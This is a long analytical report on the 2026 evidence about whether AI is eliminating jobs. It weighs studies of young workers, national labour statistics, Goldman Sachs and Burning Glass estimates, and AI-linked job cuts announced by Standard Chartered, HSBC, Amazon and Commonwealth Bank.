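The first section's example of a firm with 100 juniors suggests that AI would produce this pattern of low hiring and low turnover. Nervous employers who keep their staff and postpone recruiting would likely produce it too, so one cannot infer the motive from the pattern alone.

The main exception is California, where Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

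### Canada

Canadian evidence supports the AI explanation less. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada, groups jobs by how exposed they are to AI and how much AI is likely to assist the worker. Employment generally grew in every group between November 2022 and December 2025, though the number of programmers under 30 stagnated. Mehdi and Frenette also say that some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and that the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States might explain others.

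Statistics Canada returned to the subject in November 2026 and found, in the words of a MoneySense headline, "Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring". Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (November 2026), in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline". That makes it hard to blame AI for the Canadian slump and suggests a broader cause.

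In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that the weakness since early 2023 was greatest among teenagers. By mid-2026, more than 20 per cent of Canadians aged 15 to 19 in the labour force were unemployed, and few of them would have been applying for junior analyst jobs.

None of this rules out a smaller AI effect within the general slump. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while people lost or left jobs at about the same rate in both. But the bank was describing a rise in unemployment risk since 2019, a period that includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT was released.

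### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and remote work

Critics, including economists at Google, immediately challenged the first version of the Stanford study (Fortune, 2026). One rival explanation is that rising interest rates discouraged hiring by making borrowing more expensive. US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who made this argument, suggested that the Stanford group test it with an existing measure of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates.

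Brynjolfsson and colleagues did so, and tested several other explanations the same way. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. Each row compares occupations that are alike in the characteristic listed.

| Held constant | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
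|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to them, because the most sensitive jobs include construction work, which has little exposure to AI. The economists concede that their measure relies on rate changes before 2020 that worked mainly through goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

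Over-hiring is a more likely explanation for programmers. Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. In 2022, a tax change also stopped companies from deducting research costs, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Both factors should mainly affect technology firms and computing jobs. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computing occupations from the data, the estimate for young workers hardly changed, and when they removed technology firms, it shrank only slightly. Over-hiring and the tax change may still account for much of the trouble among young programmers, but they don't explain the rest of the gap well.

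Offshoring should mostly affect jobs that people can do remotely. But young workers also fell behind in exposed jobs that require them to work in person, such as bank teller and receptionist. The economists conclude only that outsourcing cannot be the sole cause, and this test supports little more than that.

The dispute over remote work is harder to settle. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that juniors learn less from colleagues they seldom meet, so firms hire fewer juniors. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they examined 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, each seemed to predict a fall in junior hiring. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect largely disappeared.

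Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran Lambert and Schindler's analysis on ADP data and got the opposite result. When the model included both AI exposure and remote work, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a 1.5 percentage point fall in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025, and remote work predicted no fall. The results may differ partly because Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers by a seniority code from online professional profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

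The Stanford result also looks weaker when compared with earlier years in the same data. The junior share in exposed jobs was already 0.6 points below its 2019 level in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month. It was also 0.6 points lower in 2018, which suggests 2019 was an unusually high starting point. Measured from 2018, the fall would shrink to about 0.9 points. Two large datasets support opposite answers to the same question, which is a reason to distrust confident claims about either cause.

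### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

In January 2026 Frank and colleagues published a paper titled *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. If that finding is right, the whole decline since 2022 could continue an older trend. A policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, also dates the fall in hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

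Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged earlier, but answer that the later fall was much larger than the gain before it. Using firms with records back to 2018, they found that young people in the most exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and waiters could not. These workers gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The remaining 17 took them well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

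If the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic, it should have stopped once conditions were back to normal, but it continued for more than three years. That is good evidence against the pandemic explanation, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a slower change, already under way in 2022, has been making junior office staff less attractive to employers. The economists list disrupted schooling and remote work as possible causes alongside AI.

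Falling sales do not seem to explain the decline in programming jobs. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, noted in March that employment in computer programming had fallen over two years in both France and the United States while the value the industry produced was rising. Automation would let the industry produce more with fewer people, but an industry that had hired too many people could also do this for a while.

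### Education

The last two rows of the table fit the AI explanation least well. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. Of the four estimates in those rows, only the 9.1 is statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard.

Exposure and education overlap heavily. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Comparing the most exposed fifth with the least exposed therefore largely means comparing jobs for graduates with jobs for everyone else. If employers had become less willing to hire young graduates for a reason other than AI, perhaps because the pandemic had damaged their schooling, the result would still look like an effect of AI.

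The economists answer that AI may hurt young workers most in jobs that need a degree. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so a beginner's knowledge is easiest to replace in those jobs. If so, holding education constant removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. Both readings are reasonable, and the economists treat the two estimates, 18 points and 9 points, as the ends of a range.

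Their results are also mixed when occupations are grouped by how many workers have degrees. Where over 70 per cent do, employment of young workers has fallen with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs, which suggests a problem with graduate work in general. But where fewer than 30 per cent do, it has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed. A shortage of well-taught graduates can't explain falling employment among young clerks without degrees.

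William Rodgers and Alice Kassens attribute young people's difficulties to the business cycle, because people without a job suffer most when employers do little hiring or firing. Office careers often start at 22 or later, after university, so a general hiring freeze could show up in this age group and these occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where that explanation is weaker.

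### Evidence that points to AI

The most direct evidence that AI affects employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works through it with the model's help (assistance). Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these records to score occupations for each kind of use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 per cent lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for automation. This effect shrank steadily with age. Higher assistance scores made no significant difference for the youngest group and went with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

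Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that combination. But the tasks that people hand over entirely to AI are likely to be routine, and employers may have had other reasons to want fewer beginners for routine work, such as older software.

The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 per cent for young workers in the most exposed fifth. This is hard to interpret because the fall was greatest in the West, where much of the technology industry is, so heavy use of AI may partly reflect where technology firms were cutting back.

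The size of the national effect is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's records for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP records but by only 2 points in the survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and young people may have found work at small companies outside the sample. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey also explain part of the discrepancy.

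The two sources nearly agree on the slump in professional services, information and finance, at 23 points in ADP and 21 in the government survey. These industries offer many of the junior office jobs Altman was talking about. The sources differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers gaining ground.

### What the comparison can show about cause

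These records show that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind at the firms in the sample, mainly because of lower hiring. Causes that affect all young workers alike, or everyone in an occupation alike, are unlikely to explain this. But the records cannot show that AI is responsible, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure, and anything else that affected young workers in those occupations at about the same time would produce the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results descriptive.

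The 19 per cent gap would not be the share of jobs that AI has destroyed even if AI had caused all of it, because one worker can add to it twice. A graduate who fails to become a junior analyst and takes a warehouse job instead lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group.

The French Treasury, DG Trésor, noted in June 2026 that firms' adoption of AI remained modest and that too little time had passed since ChatGPT's release for researchers to determine AI's total effect on employment. Better evidence would come from comparing firms that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans with similar firms that did not adopt it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compare adopters with similar non-adopters, but nobody has found a convincing way to isolate adoption that was unrelated to hiring plans.

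### What was known on 26 May 2026

When Altman spoke to Comyn, the latest version of the Stanford study, from November 2025, reported a 16 per cent relative decline. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger had published their findings on junior staff, and Anthropic had published its finding of a 14 per cent fall in hiring. Frank and colleagues had argued that the trouble began before ChatGPT. Altman could therefore say with good reason that AI had not eliminated entry-level office jobs on a large scale. Taking him to mean that those jobs were unharmed would ignore several studies that suggested otherwise, none of which he mentioned in the published accounts of the interview.

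The August revision strengthened the evidence of harm to young workers in exposed jobs. The gap had grown from 15 to 19 per cent in under a year, rather than fading as the pandemic receded. But the revision also weakened the case that AI was to blame, because the firm-adjusted estimate became less stable. In the autumn's studies, the French results resembled the American ones, while the Canadian results pointed to a wider slump in youth hiring. In December 2026 there was still support for Altman's relief about the number of jobs lost, but young people looking for a first office job had less reason to share it than in May.

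## What national statistics and employer data show for the whole workforce

A jobs apocalypse would have to reach well beyond the youngest office workers. Total employment would fall, or at least the kinds of work people do would change unusually fast. By late 2026, US statistics for the whole workforce showed little sign of either. Office industries, however, had been losing jobs for more than three years, which is unusual outside a recession. Economists disagree about how much of that loss AI caused.

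Altman never said how many lost jobs would amount to an apocalypse, but a Goldman Sachs forecast gives some idea of scale. In January 2026 the investment bank's economists expected AI to displace 6 to 7 per cent of US jobs over the period in which companies adopt it, according to Fortune (2026). That is 10 to 12 million jobs in a workforce of roughly 165 million. Yet they expected unemployment to rise by only about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or a million people, which makes sense only if the losses come gradually and most people find other work. If ten million people lost their jobs in a single year and none found another, the rate would rise by about six points.

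### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, measures how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States is changing and compares the pace with earlier periods of new technology. Its researchers explained the approach in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, an article for the Washington think tank Brookings. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, they reasoned, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk would shrink.

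The Lab summarises the change in a dissimilarity index. To calculate one, take each occupation's share of employment at two dates, add up the differences while ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the result. Suppose an economy has only four kinds of work:

| | Share at the start | Share three years later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 20% | 17% | 3 |
| Programmers | 10% | 9% | 1 |
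| Carers | 30% | 33% | 3 |
| Everyone else | 40% | 41% | 1 |

The differences add up to 8, and the index is half of that, so 4 per cent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The Yale researchers tracked the index from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, from the arrival of computers and from the arrival of the internet, and compared the pace of change over similar periods.

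In the 33 months after ChatGPT came out, the mix of jobs changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes a description of the gap as "not a large difference". The faster pace had begun before ChatGPT's release. The shares of people in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure hardly changed.

The Lab found much the same in later updates. Using data through March 2026, two months before Altman spoke in Sydney, it found no statistically significant fall in employment in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment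 or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival at work either.

This is good evidence that no jobs apocalypse had begun, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, because computers and the internet took decades to change work fully. Even if AI eventually disrupts work as much as computers did, its first few years should look about like this.

The index can also miss real changes. If every law firm replaced its junior lawyers with senior ones, the index would stay at zero, because both count as lawyers. The Yale researchers acknowledged that their method might miss small early effects, which they compared to "a small fire starting on the stove", but they were confident it would detect large ones. They considered their results compatible with AI hurting people early in their careers.

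AI's presence in an occupation is also hard to measure. The researchers found little correlation between exposure scores and records of how people used Anthropic's Claude, where coding dominated and writing was overrepresented. A poor measure will make any true link between AI and jobs look weaker than it is, which could partly explain why the October update found no connection.

### Finding another job

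By 2025 the Budget Lab had also found no rise in the share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations. Early in 2026 it reported that people from highly exposed jobs were staying unemployed for about as long as before, according to Briefly's summary of a Fortune story on the report.

Economists at US regional Federal Reserve banks have since found more cause for concern. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed in November, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young people. They were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs any faster than other people.

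That is hard to reconcile with Yale's results. One possible reason is that Kaymak ranked occupations by what AI can do, while Yale's October analysis used measures of AI use. The difference between occupations may also be real but too small to notice among the other causes of unemployment.

Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, estimate that almost all of the recent rise in unemployment comes from people taking longer to leave it. The chance of finding a job fell most for people with stable work histories, so the problem is not confined to beginners. It also fell more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others.

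But too few people belong to both groups to explain the national decline. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso calculated that workers less exposed to AI account for roughly half of the fall in job-finding since mid-2023. Even if AI caused the entire fall among more exposed workers, something else would have to explain the half among less exposed workers.

The Dallas Fed found a link between exposure to AI and falling employment only for younger workers. Their employment fell mainly because fewer of them were moving straight into jobs from outside the workforce. Layoffs and slow job-finding among the unemployed mattered less. The Dallas Fed judged the effect on total unemployment to be slight so far.

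The Dallas result points to a gap in any measure that sorts unemployed people by their last occupation, because graduates who have never had a job have no last occupation. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoided this problem by looking at all recent graduates, including those who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. It found no statistically significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026.

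### Goldman Sachs's 16,000 jobs a month

In April 2026 Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had cut US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Over twelve months that comes to about 192,000 jobs, or a little over 0.1 per cent of the workforce.

Peng distinguished between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. According to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), she combined a score for how easily AI could displace each occupation with an International Monetary Fund economists' index of how far AI could complement its workers. Customer service agents and interior designers are both exposed to AI, for instance, but designers do less structured work and have to visit sites. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors had the highest risk of replacement,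 while judges and construction managers were among those AI was most likely to help. Peng estimated that replacement had subtracted about 25,000 jobs a month and that assistance had added about 9,000, Fortune (2026) reported.

To estimate job losses from the scores, an economist has to assume what would have happened without AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that high-risk occupations employ 20 million people and grew 0.5 per cent in a year, while low-risk occupations grew 2 per cent. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, AI reduced employment by 300,000 jobs, or 25,000 a month. But if high-risk work was already growing one percentage point more slowly before AI, perhaps because older software was replacing clerks, the same employment figures imply a loss of 100,000 jobs, or about 8,000 a month.

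Peng thought the true loss was probably smaller than her headline figure. Her estimate doesn't fully count the people hired to build data centres, or the extra demand for workers when AI makes companies more productive and people richer. Her colleague Joseph Briggs later put the loss at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, according to the Miami Herald.

Another Goldman measure suggests that the damage is limited. If AI were cutting jobs in some occupations while others needed staff, unemployed people would increasingly have the wrong experience for the vacancies. In May 2026 Peng and Ronnie Walker wrote that this mismatch between occupations had declined since 2022 and was slightly below its pre-pandemic level. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found the mismatch no worse than before, though Fortune (2026) notes that the bank did not separate cases where AI replaces workers from cases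 where it assists them. Peng and Walker warned that bottlenecks could form later.

Goldman's Briggs still expected AI to displace about 15 million US workers over the next decade. That is an average of 125,000 a month, five times the rate of replacement Peng estimated for the past year. Goldman's estimates support Altman's account of what had happened by May, but its forecast depends on job losses speeding up a great deal.

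### How many office jobs are missing

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo cofounded, published a much larger number. They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment was about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

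White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for less than half of the missing jobs. The rest are jobs that were never added. Other industries added 4.4 million jobs in the same period. The report attributed the gap mostly to employers not hiring, but cautioned that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of it.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which years' growth is projected forward. Earlier in 2026, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, estimated a gap twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. Levanon 
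calculated that employment in finance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019, and extended that trend from the end of 2019. Growth from 2005 to 2019 was slower because that period includes the financial crisis, when many offices cut staff, so projecting it forward gives a smaller gap. Levanon's industries also seem to include a few million more jobs than those in the November report, which accounts for some of the difference.

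Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) provides a third baseline. Levanon's industries gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have lost an average of 19,000 a month since. If the gains had continued until May 2026, these industries would have about 2.5 million more jobs.

| What would have happened otherwise | Missing jobs |
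|---|---|
| Employment stays at its April 2023 level | 0.7 million |
| Growth at the 2005–19 pace | 1.5 million |
| Monthly gains at the average for the decade to April 2023 | about 2.5 million |
| Growth at the 2015–19 pace | 3 million |

Levanon rejects the idea that companies were just correcting for hiring too many people in the pandemic. He points out that office employment had only returned to its trend by late 2022, and that information, the sector closest to technology, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap between employment and that trend. The point about the information sector is a good one, but the first point depends on the trend he chose. If he had assumed slower growth, the same 2022 employment would look like over-hiring. He also takes the widening of the gap as a sign of lasting change, but because the trend line keeps rising, the gap will widen as long as employment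 stays flat, whatever the cause.

His argument from output is better. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these industries produce more than 40 per cent of US GDP with about 20 per cent of the country's workers, and that they have kept growing while employing fewer people. As with programming in France, this is evidence against a collapse in demand, but it does not show whether the jobs were lost to automation or to a correction of earlier over-hiring. The same article dates the peak in office employment to November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, while the June article, which uses later figures, dates it to April 2023. Both dates are early for AI to have started the decline, although AI could have prolonged it.

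Goldman's estimate and the Burning Glass gap cannot both measure AI's effect on jobs. Even if AI had reduced employment by 16,000 jobs every month since April 2023, when companies used it much less, the total by October 2026 would be about 670,000, less than half of Burning Glass's smaller figure of 1.5 million. AI may well be one cause of the missing office jobs, but attributing all 1.5 million to AI requires much stronger evidence than a trend line.

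### Job adverts

Job adverts usually reflect changes in employers' plans before employment figures do. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of adverts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, according to the November report. Across the broader economy, the share had barely changed. If entry-level posts normally made up 40 per cent of a firm's adverts, a fall of that size would reduce their share to between 37 and 39 per cent. The fall is noticeable but modest, and the average used for comparison includes the unusual hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

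Other data on job adverts suggest a general slowdown. The data company Revelio Labs found that new adverts for white-collar jobs fell 12.7 per cent between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. Adverts for blue-collar jobs fell almost as much, by 11.9 per cent, even though AI can do little of the work in most of those jobs.

Job adverts did decline more in exposed occupations, but that decline also began before ChatGPT, according to a Brookings review of the research. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who blamed interest rates, also show how an ordinary hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, everyone gets a year older and there are no new 22-year-olds. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while every other age group stays the same size.

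Hiring had not collapsed by the autumn. In late September, the economist Guy Berger (2026) wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that there was mounting evidence that the year's recovery in the US labour market had regained some momentum.

### Whether the heaviest users of AI hire the most

Altman told CNBC in June 2026 that the heaviest adopters of AI he knew were also hiring the most. He said companies talking about AI layoffs were, "as a general rule", adopting it the least, and he called AI "a convenient way to explain" the cuts.

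The companies Altman knows are not a representative sample. Many of them presumably buy from OpenAI, and he was talking about firms that had adopted its coding tools. Software companies and well-funded start-ups would have been hiring for other reasons.

Broader data mostly fail to support the first half of his claim:

- In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same fall in young people's employment as the American studies, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).
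- In France, the central bank's study found no significant difference in total employment between intensive users and other firms.
- In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger updated their finding that adopters lose juniors relative to other firms. In their 2026 version, senior employment followed much the same trend as before, and adopters were dropping the tasks AI can do from their adverts for junior staff.

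If firms that adopt AI lose junior staff and gain no extra senior staff, their total headcount falls relative to other firms, which is the opposite of what Altman described. The Danish result fits poorly with the pessimistic view too, since it suggests that firms promoting AI are not cutting staff any faster than others. But an employer's encouragement is only a rough measure of AI use, because people can use a chatbot at work without being encouraged to, or ignore one that is recommended.

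Some evidence supports Altman's claim. Encoura, an education company, cites a Strada Institute report that links deeper AI adoption with job creation. Goldman Sachs describes recent research in which job adverts rose at companies where AI mostly assists people and fell at those where it mostly replaces them.

Even a strong link between adoption and hiring would not show that AI creates jobs. Growing firms have the money to buy new tools and fewer old systems to replace, and they would be hiring anyway. In this invented example, AI reduces employment growth by two percentage points at every firm that adopts it:

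| | Growing firms | Stagnant firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 100 | 100 |
| Firms that adopt AI | 70 | 20 |
| Employment growth without AI | 10% | 0% |
| Employment growth with AI | 8% | −2% |

The 90 adopters grow by 5.8 per cent on average and the 110 other firms by 2.7 per cent, even though AI leaves every adopter with fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that AI helps firms hire. To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to compare adopters with other firms that were growing at similar rates before the adopters started using AI.

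Competition can also make hiring at firms that adopt AI a poor guide to total employment. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to lower its prices, wins clients from a rival and hires 20 people, while the rival lets 30 go. AI has created jobs at the firm that adopted it, but the industry has lost ten. Altman's observation could therefore be accurate without showing whether total employment rose or fell. The Danish and French comparisons are limited in the same way, because AI could change employment across a whole industry without making adopters differ much from non-adopters.

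The second half of Altman's claim is harder to check. It would require records of how much AI each company used before it announced layoffs, and he offered none. Executives do have reasons to blame AI for job cuts their companies would have made anyway, a practice often called AI washing. But one obvious exception was Commonwealth Bank, an OpenAI partner, which had said that AI was replacing some of its jobs.

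### Losses too small for the totals

The national data can rule out a fast, general collapse. If AI had eliminated 5 per cent of US jobs over two years without creating others, the country would have lost more than eight million jobs, or about 340,000 a month. Losses that large would be obvious without a specialised measure such as a dissimilarity index.

An effect the size of Goldman's estimate is much harder to detect. Revisions lowered the payroll figures for April and May by a combined 74,000 jobs, according to the Miami Herald article that reports Briggs's estimate. That averages 37,000 a month, more than twice the 16,000 that Peng attributed to AI. Even an effect several times larger than hers could be difficult to distinguish from the effects of changes in interest rates, immigration or government spending. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* concludes that AI's effect on overall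 employment is probably small, but in a workforce this large, a small effect could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

Those people may also be concentrated in a few occupations. If, for example, 400,000 people worked as claims clerks and AI eliminated half of their jobs within two years, national unemployment would rise by little more than 0.1 percentage points, even if none of those who lost their jobs found other work. This would still be a catastrophe for the clerks, particularly in towns where one insurer is the main employer. Altman could therefore be right that there is no jobs apocalypse even if half the workers in an occupation lost their jobs.

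Headcounts also don't measure any effect AI has on pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment company Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of how people used Claude. They found no detectable effect on employment, but estimated that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7 per cent in occupations with heavy AI use after 2023. They put the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and found the largest effects among low earners.

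It is too early to rely on this estimate. Service workers show the steepest decline, but other things were also affecting their pay after 2023, including the easing of pandemic labour shortages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little divergence in base pay in the ADP payroll records, although they compared young workers. If Edlich and Slok are right, however, employers have been taking their gains from AI through lower pay growth, and job counts would understate what AI has cost workers who kept their jobs.

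## What HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Commonwealth Bank announced

In its story about Altman's reassurance, Reuters listed four companies as having announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs. That fairly describes Standard Chartered, although its plan runs to 2030. It fits the other three less well, because HSBC had published no number, Amazon had given its staff a different reason for its cuts, and Commonwealth Bank had withdrawn the only cut it had openly tied to AI.

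Unlike national statistics, a single company's records could in principle show which task the software took over and whose job was lost as a result. Companies seldom include that much detail in public announcements, and they have reasons to mention AI or to avoid mentioning it.

### Standard Chartered's plan

On 19 May 2026, a week before Altman spoke, the London-based bank Standard Chartered said it would cut 15 per cent of the roles in its corporate functions by 2030. Reuters used that percentage and the 52,000 people in those functions to calculate the "more than 7,000" jobs in most headlines, according to Aaj News' *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026). Computing's *Standard Chartered unveils job cuts as automation drive intensifies* gives the figure as about 7,800, which is 15 per cent of 52,000.

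Chief executive Bill Winters said AI and automation would drive the reduction. He told the briefing, "It's not cost-cutting," but "replacing in some cases lower-value human capital" with the money the bank was investing. The next day, Standard Chartered was trying to calm its staff about that phrase, according to Daily Sabah's *HSBC CEO appeals to staff not to fight AI* (2026).

Standard Chartered is the clearest of the four cases, because the bank named AI as a cause and gave the size of the cuts and a deadline. Its denial that it was cutting costs is less convincing, because it announced the cuts in the same strategy update as higher targets for shareholder returns, according to Reuters' *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs*.

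The plan does not necessarily mean 7,800 dismissals. Winters said staff who wanted to retrain would have the chance to move into other positions. A 15 per cent fall over four years is about 4 per cent a year, which the bank might achieve just by not replacing people who leave.

### HSBC's unconfirmed 20,000

On 19 March 2026, Bloomberg's *HSBC ‘mulls deep job cuts from multiyear AI-fueled overhaul’* (2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that the bank was considering changes that could affect around 20,000 roles, mostly in global service centres and not dealing with clients. The sources said the assessment was at an early stage. HSBC declined to comment, according to Retail Banker International, which put the bank's workforce at about 210,000.

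AI would not account for all 20,000 job cuts either. The plan covered three to five years and could include not replacing people who left and selling or closing businesses, according to Free Malaysia Today's *HSBC mulls deep job cuts as AI overhaul unfolds* (2026). HSBC had already begun looking for a buyer for its life insurance manufacturing business in Singapore. A sale would remove that business's employees from HSBC's headcount, though many may keep the same jobs under the new owner.

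GB News' *Major bank plans 20,000 job cuts in AI drive to cut costs* said the cuts would rank among the largest AI-driven reductions "ever announced by a single corporation", but HSBC had not announced any such cuts.

HSBC's executives were much vaguer in public. Finance chief Pam Kaur told a conference that AI could save money in customer service, identity checks and transaction monitoring. On 20 May, chief executive Georges Elhedery told investors and analysts that generative AI "will destroy certain jobs and will create new jobs", as quoted by Quartz (2026). Altman has been making much the same prediction since 2021.

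### Amazon's 30,000

Amazon's cuts were the largest of the four and the furthest advanced when Altman spoke. The company announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 on 28 January 2026. Together they were the largest in its history and amounted to nearly a tenth of its corporate workforce, according to ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI*. The previous record was 27,000 jobs, cut between late 2022 and early 2023.

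Beth Galetti, Amazon's senior vice president in charge of personnel, told staff in January that the company was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". She added that announcing broad reductions every few months was "not our plan", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026).

The link to AI comes mostly from Amazon's earlier statements. DW noted that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the previous summer that greater use of AI would lead to corporate job losses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentioned the company's stated plan to replace corporate workers with generative AI, but added that Amazon had also been shrinking a workforce that swelled during the pandemic. The day before the January announcement, Amazon said it was closing its remaining Fresh and Go grocery shops, which had struggled for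 years.

AI may well have made managers more willing to do without these people. But the jobs were often not the kind Altman was talking about in Sydney. He had expected beginners to lose their jobs, whereas removing layers of management tends to affect people in mid-career. Amazon's October round included senior programme managers, principal designers, applied scientists and software engineers, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*.

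### Commonwealth Bank and the voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, which hosted Altman, had already tried to replace staff with AI and failed. In June 2025, it put a voice bot on its customer enquiries phone line. The following month it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot. According to the union's press release, *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, the other cuts included staff who answered customers by online chat, work the bank was also doing in India.

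Commonwealth Bank said its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Members of the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing. In the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, they described managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to keep up.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week only weakly supports 45 redundancies. Shared among 45 people, that is about 44 calls each, or nine per working day, which allows 50 minutes per call in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Some of the staff may have worked part-time or had other duties, but that many ordinary enquiries would not normally occupy 45 people.

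The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that it had not considered everything relevant to the business and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving with a payment.

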